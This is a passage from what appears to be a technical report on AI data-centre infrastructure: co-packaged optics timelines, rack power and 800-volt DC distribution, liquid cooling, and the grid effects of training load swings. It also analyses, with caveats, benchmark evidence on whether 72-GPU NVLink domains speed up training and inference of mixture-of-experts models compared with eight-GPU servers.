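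The plan for Feynman is less clear. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts that the NVL1152 would be "all CPO" (co-packaged optics), but the company's technical blog mentioned optical links only between racks. Patel and colleagues expect copper to remain inside the racks because optics is still too costly, unreliable and hard to manufacture at that scale. They also report that Nvidia has been unable to double the speed of its electrical lanes again in the usual way. The case for replacing copper will strengthen if that problem persists.

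Nvidia's prototype for later systems moves the optical engines from the package's organic substrate to the silicon interposer. *Nvidia unveils optical interposer chip prototype for future AI servers* (Rojas, 2026) reports that this increases bandwidth density and saves power. Nvidia has also sent eight wavelengths of light through one fibre, each carrying up to 32 gigabits per second, according to TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA Optics on Interposer*. Together they carry up to 256 gigabits per second without needing a high data rate on any single wavelength, but the work is still at the research stage.

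Slower optical lanes also allow simpler electronics. According to *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026), faster lanes need less efficient drivers and eventually a DSP, which would bring back much of the cost that co-packaging removes. However, a design with many slow lanes has more lanes that can fail, so each must be more reliable.

Lightmatter's dates come from its chief executive, Nick Harris, as reported in 聯合新聞網's *Lightmatter 揭 CPO 放量時程 日月光、創意參與矽光子布局*. Marvell's senior vice president, Radha Nagarajan, expects a similar order, with near-package optics reaching the market first, in 2027 or 2028 (聯合新聞網, *AI 下一戰轉向光互連 邁威爾：NPO 2027至2028年進市場*). Ayar Labs and MediaTek finished designing their optical engines in December 2026 but had not yet received the first chips, according to Business News This Week's *Ayar Labs and MediaTek Collaborate to Tape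 Out Portfolio of Optical Engines* (2026).

Ayar Labs has demonstrated a system with eight optical engines on each of two accelerators, providing more than 100 terabits per second per accelerator, according to Business News This Week's *Ayar Labs Wins Demo of the Year Award* (2026). By comparison, a Blackwell package has 14.4 terabits per second of NVLink bandwidth, counting both directions. The demonstration used a reference design and is little evidence of how well the engines would work in thousands of accelerators.

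In March 2026 Broadcom joined Nvidia, AMD, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft in an agreement on a common optical interface for these links, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Fast-Forwarded Co-Packaged Optics Five Years Ahead of Schedule*. The engines from Ayar Labs and MediaTek follow this agreement. A common interface should make it easier for buyers to change suppliers, but the agreement does not commit any of the companies to a delivery date.

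Shortages could also delay these plans. Harris reports that lasers and fibre are in short supply and expects scale-up networks to need 10 to 100 times as much fibre as scale-out networks. The lower figure is plausible, because NVLink gives a Blackwell GPU nine times the bandwidth of a 100-gigabyte-per-second network adapter. Sending data both ways through the same fibre, as Lightmatter proposes, would halve the amount of fibre needed. Nagarajan adds that the supply of indium phosphide, which the lasers are made from, is growing more slowly than demand.

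Given these dates, suppliers other than Google and Huawei are unlikely to offer large optical scale-up domains before 2028. Even the companies selling the engines do not expect to deliver co-packaged versions in volume before the end of that year.

### Repair, yield and competing designs

In *3D optoelectronics and co-packaged optics*, Yi and Wilkerson (2026) argue that developers pay too much attention to energy per bit and too little to repair. Pluggable modules are among the parts data centres replace most often, and a technician can swap one without switching off the machine. When an optical engine inside a package fails, the operator may have to replace the entire package or board.

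Removable light sources partly address this objection, since lasers are a common point of failure. However, Nvidia's switch has 18 sources for 144 ports, so if the sources share the load equally, one failure affects eight ports until a technician replaces the source. The engines remain in the package, and Lambda's announcement does not include their failure rate.

A failed optical engine costs much more on an accelerator than on a switch, because the accelerator package also holds the compute dies and the memory. Adding engines also lowers the yield. If each engine had a 1% chance of being faulty after assembly, about 8% of accelerators with eight engines would have at least one faulty engine. This is a good reason to put co-packaged optics on switches first, as Nvidia plans to do.

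Heat is a related concern. Some optical engines use tiny ring-shaped modulators, whose wavelength shifts when their temperature changes by a few degrees. A GPU's power rises and falls with its workload, so an engine next to it may need heaters and control circuits that use up some of the energy saved. Lambda's low temperatures are encouraging, but they come from liquid-cooled switches, and an accelerator package is a harsher environment. Yi and Wilkerson have no failure data from working systems either, so they identify risks without showing how large they are.

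Near-package optics would avoid much of the repair problem and some of the heat. James (2026), in *Near-packaged optics (NPO) gains ground as the industry hedges*, reports that it has gained support because of the difficulties with full co-packaging, and that analysts expect it to sell in volume until the end of the decade. It may also cost less if operators can replace a faulty engine separately. Prices are hard to compare because most public figures come from sellers. Harris, for example, claims that one of Lightmatter's products would cut network spending in a typical 1-gigawatt data centre by 16%, or about $1.6 billion.

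Pluggable modules are improving too. Investing News Network's *NVIDIA and Cisco Introduce New Pluggable Optics Form Factor* reports that in October 2026 the two companies announced a new type with lanes of 400 gigabits per second. It would take up about the same space as a current module, carry four times as much data and be 1.3 times as energy-efficient. If a current module uses 16 picojoules per bit, the new one would use about 12, compared with 7 for a co-packaged engine and its laser. Many operators may accept that difference in the scale-out network because pluggable modules are easier to repair. In the scale-up domain, where each GPU sends about nine times as much data, the same difference per bit would use about nine times as much extra power.

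## Power delivery and cooling in a dense rack

Designers pack accelerators tightly because the fastest copper links reach only about a metre. An NVL72 cabinet therefore has to draw enough power for 72 packages and remove an equal amount of heat.

### Rack power on paper and in use

A rack of ordinary cloud servers draws 5 to 15 kilowatts, according to Counterpoint Research's *Overcoming Scale-Up Challenges in AI Rackscale Compute Systems* (2025). The first NVL72 needed about ten times as much.

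| Rack | Accelerators | Power (kW) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud servers | none | 5 to 15 | typical range |
| Four DGX B300 servers | 32 | about 56 | vendor's design figure |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | about 120 | vendor's design figure |
| GB200 at Meta, two racks | 72 | about 98 | operator's budget, checked by measurement |
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 135 to 140 | vendor's design figure |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 227 | vendor's design figure, highest setting |
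| Kyber | 144 | 570 to 700 | plans and forecasts |

Most vendor figures are thermal design power (TDP), the level operators should plan electricity supply and cooling for. NVIDIA gives a TDP of 227 kilowatts for Vera Rubin but warns that TDP does not predict a rack's actual power draw. Short peaks can exceed TDP; Lenovo Press, for example, lists the GB300 rack at a TDP of 135 kilowatts, with peaks of up to 155 kilowatts.

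StorageReview's *NVIDIA Moves 800-VDC Power Architecture From Concept to Production* gives a higher figure for Vera Rubin, 330 kilowatts, which probably describes the rack's power supplies. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) reports that the rack has four 110-kilowatt power shelves, one of them a spare, so the other three can deliver 330 kilowatts.

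The Kyber power figures are the least certain. Fudzilla's *Nvidia wants to kill off AC power in AI data centres* (2025) attributes a figure of 600 kilowatts per rack to Nvidia. StorageReview gives 570 kilowatts for the third generation of racks, and Counterpoint Research expects 700 or more.

The best public measurements come from *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026), which describes a 150-megawatt Meta site with about 83,000 GB200 GPUs. Meta puts 36 GPUs in each rack and connects two racks to form a 72-GPU domain. It budgeted 49.2 kilowatts per rack, although a rack would draw 72 kilowatts if every component peaked at once. When engineers ran a language model with each GPU capped at 1,020 watts, below the 1,200-watt maximum, the 70th percentile of the rack's power readings roughly matched the budget. They used this percentile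 because the racks' sensors read too high, and it agreed best with more accurate meters elsewhere in the building.

A 72-GPU domain at Meta draws about 98 kilowatts, nearly a fifth less than the 120 kilowatts in Nvidia's design. The power cap on the GPUs explains part of the difference. Meta's version has twice as many CPUs and twice the scale-out bandwidth per GPU, so the lower draw doesn't come from leaner hardware.

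### From 54 volts to 800

In an NVL72, power supplies convert the building's alternating current (AC) to direct current (DC) at about 54 volts. A busbar, a thick copper bar at the back of the rack, carries it to the trays. The current I is the power P divided by the voltage V:

I = P / V

A rack drawing 120 kilowatts at 54 volts needs about 2,200 amperes. The rack specification presented at Hot Chips (2025) has a 1,400-ampere busbar. This is probably sufficient because the rack has two groups of power supplies, so no part of the busbar has to carry the full current. Even so, XPU.pub's *Nvidia racks using 800 V* reports that the busbars in the first GB200 racks heated up under load.

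A 600-kilowatt rack would need about 11,000 amperes at 54 volts but only 750 at 800 volts. SemiAnalysis gives 12,500 amperes for the older design, which corresponds to 48 volts.

The power lost as heat in a conductor of resistance R grows with the square of the current:

loss = I² × R

A busbar with a resistance of 0.1 milliohms would lose about 0.5 kilowatts in a 120-kilowatt rack and 12 kilowatts in a 600-kilowatt rack, because five times the current causes 25 times the loss. At 800 volts, the same bar would lose less than 0.06 kilowatts in the 600-kilowatt rack.

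Designers could also lower the resistance by using thicker copper. NVIDIA calculates that a 1-megawatt rack at 54 volts would need up to 200 kilograms of copper busbar, or up to 200 tonnes for a 1-gigawatt data centre. At $15,000 a tonne, 200 tonnes would cost $3 million, a tiny part of the price of such a site, so the expense is a weak argument for changing the voltage.

The space that power shelves take up is a better argument. An NVL72 has up to eight of them. NVIDIA says the shelves in a one-megawatt rack would take up to 64 rack units, each 4.4 centimetres high. The racks XPU.pub describes have 42 units, so the shelves would leave no room for accelerators.

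Nvidia's 800-volt design moves the conversion from AC to DC out of the compute rack. The trays still need a lower voltage, but the heavy current now travels only a short distance. Voice&Data's *Vertiv expands 800 VDC portfolio for high-density AI data centres* describes a converter one rack unit high that supplies up to 90 kilowatts at 54 volts. A 600-kilowatt rack would need seven of these converters, which would give off about 9 kilowatts of heat even at their peak efficiency of 98.5%.

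NVIDIA claims that distributing power at 800 volts DC makes the whole chain from the grid to the accelerators up to 5% more efficient, mainly because it needs fewer conversions. It also claims that the same conductors can carry 85% more power than at 415 volts AC. Most of that increase follows from the voltages. Per ampere, three AC conductors carry about 240 watts each and two DC conductors carry 400 watts each, which is 67% more before losses.

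High-voltage DC also brings a safety problem. Alternating current falls to zero 100 or 120 times a second, which helps extinguish an arc when someone opens a connection, but direct current does not fall to zero in this way. The specification for the new racks therefore requires arc detection and connectors that cannot be unplugged under load, according to StorageReview.

In 2025 Nvidia planned full-scale production of 800-volt data centres for 2027, together with Kyber. The current roadmap is more gradual. StorageReview reports that power racks, cabinets that stand beside the compute racks and convert the hall's AC supply, are due in the third quarter of 2026. Converters for an entire row should follow in the third quarter of 2027. Solid-state transformers, which would convert medium-voltage grid power to 800 volts DC in one step, are targeted for 2029.

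The power rack is optional for Vera Rubin customers, according to TrendForce research in TechNews' *NVIDIA 800V Power Rack 成 Vera Rubin 選用方案，預估至 Rubin Ultra 世代擴大採用* (2026). TrendForce expects wider use with Rubin Ultra. If Kyber is delayed to 2028, customers won't have the strongest reason to buy 800-volt equipment until then.

Suppliers are nevertheless committing to the change. NVIDIA's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* reports that more than 80 companies are building to a specification NVIDIA developed with Google and Microsoft, although the part covering solid-state transformers was only at version 0.3 in July 2026. The Chinese company Envision claims to have the first commercial system of this kind operating at an AI campus in Inner Mongolia. TechRadar's *Has China cracked the AI data center power problem?* notes that Envision has published no independent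 measurements of the system's efficiency or cost.

### Getting the heat out

The coolant a rack needs depends on its power P, the coolant's heat capacity c and the rise in temperature ΔT between inlet and outlet:

flow = P / (c × ΔT)

Water absorbs about 4.2 kilojoules per kilogram for each degree it warms. If it warms by 10 degrees, a 120-kilowatt rack needs about 2.9 litres per second, a Vera Rubin rack at full power needs about 5.4, and a 600-kilowatt rack needs about 14. A 20-degree rise would halve the flow, but the water would leave hotter, and any chips near the end of its path would run hotter too.

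Air absorbs about 1.2 kilojoules per cubic metre for each degree it warms, roughly 3,500 times less than the same volume of water. Removing 120 kilowatts of heat with air that warms by 10 degrees would take 10 cubic metres of air per second. That air would have to pass through a rack front of 1.2 square metres at about 30 kilometres per hour. Vendors therefore use liquid to remove most of the heat. In the GB300 rack, liquid removes 118 kilowatts and air removes 18, according to Lenovo Press' *Lenovo NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. Hashrate Index describes the Vera Rubin rack as entirely liquid-cooled.

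The liquid flows through cold plates on the packages and then through a heat exchanger, which transfers the heat to the building's water loop. That loop carries the heat outside. The two liquids never mix, so dirt from the building's pipes cannot clog the plates' narrow channels.

Nvidia designed the Vera Rubin rack for coolant that arrives at 45°C. Warm coolant saves electricity because outdoor air can cool it for much of the year without refrigeration. The saving depends on the climate. Nvidia expects a site in Ireland to need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, while a site in Arizona may need it for much of the year and chillers during the worst heat.

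Warm coolant leaves less thermal margin at the chip. Nvidia has raised Rubin's power from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts per package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*. Spheron, a cloud provider, notes that Nvidia has not published this figure. Rubin's two large dies cover about 17 square centimetres, so if they produce nearly all the heat, each square centimetre gives off about 135 watts.

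A chip runs hotter than its coolant by the heat it gives off per unit area times the thermal resistance of the layers between them. With an illustrative resistance of 0.3°C for each watt per square centimetre, Rubin would run about 40°C above the coolant, at 85°C. Doubling the power over the same area would raise that to about 126°C, too hot for reliable operation. Busy parts of a die also run hotter than the die's average.

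At 2.3 kilowatts, Rubin would already be at the top of the range that TSMC's test package could handle with a conventional lid, and TSMC used cooler water. Spreading the packages over more racks would not help, because the limit applies to each package. A vendor has to lower the clock speed, use more silicon for the same work, or bring the coolant closer to the die.

### Load swings in training

In synchronous training, thousands of accelerators compute and wait for data together, so their power use rises and falls in step. *EasyRider* (2026) shows a rack's power dropping rapidly by 80%. If all the GPU racks at Meta's site did this together, demand would fall by about 95 megawatts almost at once.

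Generators cannot follow such rapid changes in demand. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) warns that sudden steps in demand can set off twisting vibrations in generator shafts. Repeated swings in demand are also dangerous if their frequency matches one at which generators naturally oscillate against each other. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) identifies slow cycles as the main risk of this kind, sometimes with a faster ripple of 5 to 30 cycles per second on top.

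This work relies mainly on models and power traces. The best-known grid event had a different cause, which was equipment reacting to a change in voltage. In July 2024, about 1.5 gigawatts of data-centre load in Northern Virginia disconnected within seconds, according to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026). The event still indicates how much load a grid can lose at once when data centres cluster in one place.

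Vendors can smooth power swings inside the rack. NVIDIA puts capacitors that store 400 joules per GPU in the Vera Rubin rack, or about 29 kilojoules in total, and claims that they cut peak current by up to 25%. An 80% drop from full power is about 180 kilowatts, which the capacitors could offset for only 0.16 seconds. Spreading that drop evenly over 30 seconds would take about 2.7 megajoules, nearly 100 times what they store. Capacitors therefore suit the short pauses within a training step, and longer interruptions need batteries.

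Site-level batteries may not be enough on their own. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) cites a study in which one type of battery system could offset only 40% to 60% of the fluctuations, depending on the state of the grid.

Meta's remedy was a small program that runs useless multiplications on the GPUs whenever the training job leaves them idle, drawing up to 800 watts per GPU. Ardestani and colleagues report that it eliminated the pulses and slowed training by less than 3%. The program wastes electricity, however. If it ran a tenth of the time at 800 watts on 83,000 GPUs, it would use an average of 6.6 megawatts, over 4% of the site's supply.

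### Fitting dense racks into older halls

Meta's site was a traditional data centre with air cooling and no water supply for the racks. To use liquid-cooled GPUs there, Meta paired each compute rack with two cabinets that transfer the liquid's heat to the air in the hall. A 72-GPU domain spans two compute racks, so it takes up six cabinets in total. The cooling cabinets use only about 3% as much power as the servers, so their main drawback is the floor space they take up.

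The next generation of racks would be harder to power. Each of Meta's power panels can supply up to 197.5 kilowatts, enough for four of its GB200 racks at their budgeted power but not for one Vera Rubin rack at full power. NVIDIA says its 800-volt power rack needs no changes to a building's electrical system. That may be true of the voltage, but a 600-kilowatt rack still needs a feed of that capacity, which few older halls are likely to have at every rack position.

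Weight is another constraint. Hashrate Index puts a Vera Rubin rack at about 4,000 pounds, or 1.8 tonnes. On a footprint of 0.6 by 1.2 metres, that is about 2.5 tonnes per square metre. An operator whose floor can't support that load has to reinforce it or space the racks farther apart, which makes them harder to connect with copper cables.

### Rack limits and site limits

The evidence suggests that these difficulties do not cap further growth, because operators already have less dense alternatives. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* describes a standard AC-powered rack that holds four eight-GPU B300 servers and draws about 56 kilowatts. That is 1.75 kilowatts per GPU, compared with about 1.9 in the GB300 NVL72, although the buyer gives up the NVL72's 72-GPU domain.

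Operators can also reduce density without shrinking the domain by spreading it over more racks. Meta split its domain between two racks, and Huawei spread the CloudMatrix 384 over 16 racks with optical links. Current, coolant flow and floor loading all depend on how many accelerators share a cabinet, so optical links can ease all three limits by letting operators put fewer accelerators in each one.

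Optical links would use slightly more of a site's limited electricity than copper links do. By the earlier estimates, replacing the copper links in a 120-kilowatt NVL72 rack would add about 7 kilowatts with co-packaged optics and 17 with pluggable modules. A site with a fixed supply could then power about 5% fewer racks with co-packaged optics, or 12% fewer with pluggable modules.

Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allots 5 megawatts to 1,152 GPUs, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, a 1-gigawatt site could hold about 230,000 GPUs. Putting half as many GPUs in each rack would double the number of racks without changing that total.

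Ardestani and colleagues consider electricity the main bottleneck for AI data centres, ahead of the supply of accelerators. They note that total US generating capacity grew by only 41 gigawatts in 2024, while OpenAI alone has announced plans for tens of gigawatts. Joe DeLaere of Nvidia thinks the bottleneck is how fast the world can "manufacture and deploy" such sites (quoted in Dotson, 2026, *Nvidia tackles AI factory scaling bottlenecks with open rack designs*). Nvidia sells the racks and has an interest in that view, but the view also places the constraint outside the rack. Dense racks can still slow deployment if a hall first needs new pipes and wiring.

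When a site's power supply is the limit, running each accelerator at full power is wasteful. In Meta's simulations, lowering each GPU's power cap from 1,200 to 1,000 watts reduced its performance by 5% but raised the whole site's output by 9%, because the same supply could power more GPUs. Meta planned for 960 watts and raised the cap to 1,020 after measuring actual consumption. Together with software that adjusts power limits as demand changes, these steps increased the site's throughput by about 14%.

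NVIDIA claims that a similar approach, combined with 45°C cooling, lets the same power supply support up to 40% more GPUs. That figure is an increase in GPU count, and the extra GPUs fit only because the average GPU draws less power. It also depends on the workload being mostly inference, where different jobs peak at different times. Large training runs leave much less unused power to share because all the GPUs work in step.

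## What a larger domain does for training and for inference

A larger domain speeds up a model only by cutting the time its accelerators spend on communication. An ordinary eight-GPU server already has fast links between its GPUs, so the gain depends on how much data the model has to exchange among more than eight GPUs.

### How long a communication step takes

Xu and colleagues estimate the time for a communication step as

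T = r × α + D / B

Here r is the number of rounds that must run in sequence, α is the fixed delay of each round, D is the data each accelerator sends and B is the bandwidth it gets in practice. The fixed delay covers launching the operation, crossing the switches and synchronising the group. The time a transfer takes depends mainly on bandwidth if the transfer is large and on the fixed delay if it is small.

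Transfers are large in training and in prefill, the phase of inference in which a model reads the prompt, because both process thousands of tokens at once. Their size also depends on how developers split the model. Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic of every layer among accelerators, which then combine their partial results. Pipeline parallelism places different layers on different accelerators, as Cerebras does across its wafers. Mixture-of-experts models contain many subnetworks, called experts, but use only a few for each token. Expert parallelism places the experts on different accelerators, sends each token to the accelerators that hold the experts selected for it, and returns the results.

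The table shows examples from Xu and colleagues for Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model. The last two columns compare a Blackwell package's one-way NVLink bandwidth, 900 gigabytes per second, with the 50 gigabytes per second that each GPU gets between servers in SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*.

| Traffic | Data sent per accelerator | Bandwidth needed | Time at 900 GB/s | Time at 50 GB/s |
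|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism, Llama 3.1, 8,192 tokens | 470 MB | 235 to 470 GB/s | 0.5 ms | 9.4 ms |
| Pipeline parallelism, Llama 3.1, 8,192 tokens | 268 MB | 134 to 268 GB/s | 0.3 ms | 5.4 ms |
| Expert parallelism, DeepSeek-V3, 512 tokens | 117 MB | 117 to 235 GB/s | 0.1 ms | 2.3 ms |

In the Llama examples, each token consists of 16,384 two-byte numbers, so 8,192 tokens take up 268 megabytes. When eight accelerators sum their results by passing them around a ring, each sends 1.75 times that amount. Xu and colleagues allow one to two milliseconds for each Llama transfer. For DeepSeek-V3, they assume that every token goes to eight experts, all on other accelerators, and allow 0.5 to 1 millisecond for the round trip.

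All three kinds of traffic would overload the 50-gigabyte link at these time limits. Pipeline traffic is still the easiest to send over it, because it occurs only between one group's layers and the next group's, whereas tensor parallelism needs collectives in every layer.

In decode, the data for one token of Llama 3.1 is only 33 kilobytes, and even the 50-gigabyte-per-second link could carry the data for a collective in just over a microsecond. Fixed delays matter far more because the model needs about 252 collectives per token. A delay of 5 microseconds in each adds up to 1.3 milliseconds per token. A delay of 30 microseconds adds up to 7.6 milliseconds, which alone would limit a user to about 130 tokens per second. A network that slow would also exceed the budget of 4 to 10 microseconds that Xu and colleagues derive for this model.

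Developers can often keep such collectives inside a small domain. Meta runs Llama 3.1 405B on two H100 servers, with tensor parallelism inside each server and a pipeline between them, so the frequent collectives stay within a server. The 16-bit weights would fit in six B200s by the method Xu and colleagues use, so one newer server could hold the whole model. A dense model of this size, which uses all its weights for every token, probably gains little from a 72-GPU domain.

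### Training on thousands of GPUs

A large training run has to use the scale-out network however large the domain is. Xu and colleagues calculate that training Llama 3.1 405B in 60 days takes about 18,500 H100s, and Meta reports using more than 16,000. Meta combined eight-way tensor parallelism with 16 pipeline stages, so each copy of the model occupied 128 GPUs. With 18,500 GPUs, about 145 copies would train side by side on different text, which is called data parallelism. The copies have to combine their gradients, the corrections to the weights, after each step. With larger domains, the GPUs can add up more of the gradients over fast links before sending the sums to other domains.

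Communication slows training only when it is exposed, meaning that the GPUs have nothing to compute in the meantime. If exposed communication takes up a share f of each step and a larger domain removes a share s of it, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f × s)

If exposed communication takes up 20% of each step (f) and the larger domain removes three-quarters of it (s), the training run is about 1.18 times as fast. Removing all of it would make the run 1.25 times as fast. SemiAnalysis puts the full cost of a GPU-hour at $2.21 in a GB200 NVL72, 13% more than the $1.95 in a B200 server. At those prices, the faster run would cost about 4% less than on B200 servers. If exposed communication took up less than about 16% of each step, the run would cost more on the rack, although it would still finish sooner.

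The actual share varies widely with the training method. Raffi and colleagues measured it on a GB300 NVL72, an eight-GPU A100 server and four supercomputers whose servers have four or eight GPUs. It stayed below roughly 10% in the A100 server but rose to between 41% and 58% in some configurations on the NVL72. On the supercomputers, it ranged from about 30% to more than 60% with only a few servers.

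Ordinary data parallelism benefited most clearly from the larger domain. With 32 to 64 GPUs, the NVL72 kept 80% to 85% of the efficiency of its smallest run. The four supercomputers lost 10% to 30% of their efficiency each time the number of GPUs doubled, and some fell below 50% at 64 GPUs. Their networks give each GPU only 12.5 to 25 gigabytes per second between servers, so a current network would narrow the gap. The test also used a small vision model, which does little computation that can overlap with the communication.

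Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) divides the weights among a group of GPUs and fetches each part while the GPUs are still computing with the previous one. Exposed communication took less than 10% of its time on every system, so a larger domain can save little time in training jobs that suit this method.

These shares are probably too high, because the benchmark runs real collectives but replaces the computation with timed pauses based on the GPUs' peak rates. On one eight-GPU server, real data-parallel training took about 2.5 times as long as the benchmark. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a measured share of 40% would be 16% in practice, and removing three-quarters of it would give a 1.14-fold speed-up instead of 1.43-fold. One of the researchers works at Nvidia, though the results don't particularly favor the NVL72.

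### Mixture-of-experts training without a large domain

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. According to Xu and colleagues, DeepSeek used no tensor parallelism. It divided the layers into 16 pipeline stages and spread the experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers. Each copy of the model therefore took up 1,024 GPUs, and the cluster held two.

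This mapping avoided the collectives that tensor parallelism needs in every layer, but it sent expert traffic over the scale-out network. If tokens went to all experts equally often, seven out of eight transfers would leave the server. An NVL72 could hold the entire 64-GPU group. DeepSeek trained a leading model without a large domain, but its run does not show how much time a larger domain would have saved.

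In a more recent example, the Allen Institute for AI's *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes software for training mixture-of-experts models on eight-GPU B300 servers. The team tested models from 12.9 billion parameters on 16 GPUs to 1.2 trillion on 512, and a short experimental test reached 2.38 trillion.

Their main method of expert parallelism works within a server, where each GPU writes tokens directly into the memory of the GPU that holds the right expert. They abandoned FSDP, which had worked for their dense models, because it moved every expert's weights for every small batch, even though each token used only a few experts. In the new software, the weights stay in place and the GPUs synchronise gradients once per step.

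The largest regular configuration achieved 858 teraFLOP/s per GPU in an 8-bit format. That is about a fifth of a Blackwell package's 8-bit peak of roughly 4,400, near the bottom of the 20% to 70% range that Epoch AI found for training. Part of the loss is unrelated to the network, because the software discards intermediate values to fit the model in memory and recomputes them later. This recomputation lowered throughput by about a fifth in a separate test.

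Tao and colleagues also found that overlapping communication with computation can slow the computation by more than the overlap saves. The formula above assumes that hidden communication does not slow computation, so it can understate the benefit of faster links. The size of that benefit remains unknown without results from the same models on an NVL72. It seems likely to be larger for mixture-of-experts models than for dense ones, but still far below the multiples Nvidia advertises.

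### Nvidia's speed-up claims

When Nvidia introduced the GB200 NVL72 in 2024, it claimed up to four times the training speed and 30 times the inference speed of the same number of H100s. The comparison used a mixture-of-experts model with 1.8 trillion parameters, and the H100s were in eight-GPU servers linked by InfiniBand. The two systems therefore differed in chip, memory and domain size. For inference, Blackwell also used FP4, which the H100 does not support.

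The new chip explains much of the training claim. A B200's dense peak at 16 bits is 2.2 times that of an H100, and the ratio is similar at 8 bits. If computation sped up by this factor, the H100s would have to spend at least 45% of their time on exposed communication for a fourfold total gain, even if the NVL72 removed all communication. That is possible for a very large mixture-of-experts model with an unfavourable mapping, but well above the 20% in the earlier example.

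For decode, memory bandwidth indicates performance better than peak arithmetic does. A Blackwell package reads its memory about 2.4 times as fast as an H100, and going from 8-bit to 4-bit weights halves the amount to read. Together these account for a factor of about 4.7. The remaining factor of about 6.4 must come from the larger domain, better software and the speed at which Nvidia chose to compare the systems.

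Other comparisons with older chips have the same problem. CoreWeave, a cloud provider, reports more than six times as much throughput per GPU on a GB300 NVL72 as on H100s when running the model DeepSeek R1. Its test compared only four of the rack's GPUs with 16 H100s. Four GPUs would fit in an ordinary server, so the result doesn't measure the benefit of a 72-GPU domain. It does show that more memory per package can also reduce communication, by letting a model run on fewer packages.

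The difference is much smaller when both systems use the same type of chip. In tests by the developers of the inference program vLLM (2026), GB300s processed 20 times as many tokens per GPU as H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory, but only 12% more than B300s in eight-GPU servers. Some of these tests used groups of only two GPUs, which don't use a large domain. Most of the twentyfold gain evidently came from the chip, its memory and FP4.

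Performance can also rise substantially without a larger domain. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) report in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* that the newest rack, Vera Rubin, delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt and five times the performance per dollar on DeepSeek R1, based on engineering samples. Both racks have 72 packages, so the gain has to come from better chips, memory, links and software.

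Nvidia's own figures are higher. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* claims that the GB300 NVL72 delivers up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt of the H100 generation, and credits the larger domain and its software. For Vera Rubin, Nvidia claims up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300 NVL72 at 160 tokens per second per user. SemiAnalysis, whose test Nvidia used, had not yet reviewed that result. A ratio measured at one chosen speed can become very large near the older system's maximum speed, where that system's throughput approaches zero.

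### The same chip in eight-GPU and 72-GPU domains

SemiAnalysis's public benchmark, InferenceX, measures throughput per GPU at different speeds per user. Operators trade throughput against speed by changing the batch size.

A May 2026 comparison by SemiAnalysis comes closest to isolating the effect of a larger domain. The firm ran DeepSeek R1 in FP4 on a GB200 NVL72 and on B200 servers, with the same software, 1,024 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens. Both systems used separate GPUs for prefill and decode. Nvidia's engineers supplied the settings for both, so poor tuning of one system is unlikely to explain the result.

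| Speed per user (tokens/s) | GB200 NVL72 (tokens/s per GPU) | B200 servers (tokens/s per GPU) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14,125 | 12,292 | 1.15 |
| 75 | 9,379 | 6,968 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 6,781 | 3,047 | 2.23 |
| 125 | 4,130 | 941 | 4.39 |
| 150 | 1,922 | 583 | 3.30 |
| 200 | 432 | 332 | 1.30 |
| 250 | 186 | 193 | 0.97 |

The advantage in the middle of the table comes from spreading the experts over more GPUs. DeepSeek R1 has 256 experts in each of its roughly 60 mixture-of-experts layers. With eight-way expert parallelism, a GPU holds 32 experts from each layer and reads the weights of those that tokens are routed to. With 32-way parallelism, it holds only eight, so it reads fewer weights and uses each one for tokens from more users.

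Spreading the experts over more GPUs also increases the traffic between them, and each token needs about 120 exchanges, two for every layer. SemiAnalysis explains that NVLink is fast enough for the GPUs to do useful work during most of the time these exchanges take. Each GPU has an eighteenth of that bandwidth between B200 servers, so it would have to wait for the exchanges to finish. The fastest B200 settings therefore never spread the experts over more than eight GPUs.

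The rack has little advantage at either end of the table. Above about 200 tokens per second per user, few requests share each GPU, and the best settings on both systems use eight-way parallelism. At the slow end, batches are so large that each GPU already uses every weight many times, and the best settings on both systems spread the experts over only four GPUs.

The peak ratio of 4.39 is uncertain because SemiAnalysis interpolated the GB200's throughput at 125 tokens per second per user, having listed no measurement between 91 and 164. If throughput fell by a constant percentage for each additional token per second, it would be about 3,200 at that speed, and the rack's lead would still be large, at about 3.4 times. After accounting for the rack's higher cost, SemiAnalysis calculates that tokens from the B200 servers cost 3.9 times as much as the rack's at 125 tokens per second per user, but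 slightly less at 225 and above.

For this model, the larger domain can help more than a newer chip. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — B300 vs GB200 NVL72* compares the older GB200 in the rack with the newer B300 in eight-GPU servers. The rack delivered 42% more throughput per GPU than the servers at 93 tokens per second per user, and 2.3 times as much at 162.

Another widely cited comparison, SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5*, reports that the rack's peak throughput per GPU was 3.1 times that of B200 servers for Kimi K2.5, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters. The comparison is harder to interpret because only the rack had separate GPUs for prefill and decode, and its best result used just eight GPUs for each decode group, as many as an ordinary server has. In SemiAnalysis' newer results for the Kimi K2 family, the rack had 2.4 times the B200 servers' throughput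 at 64 tokens per second per user but about the same throughput at 103. The gain again depends heavily on the speed the operator wants to offer.

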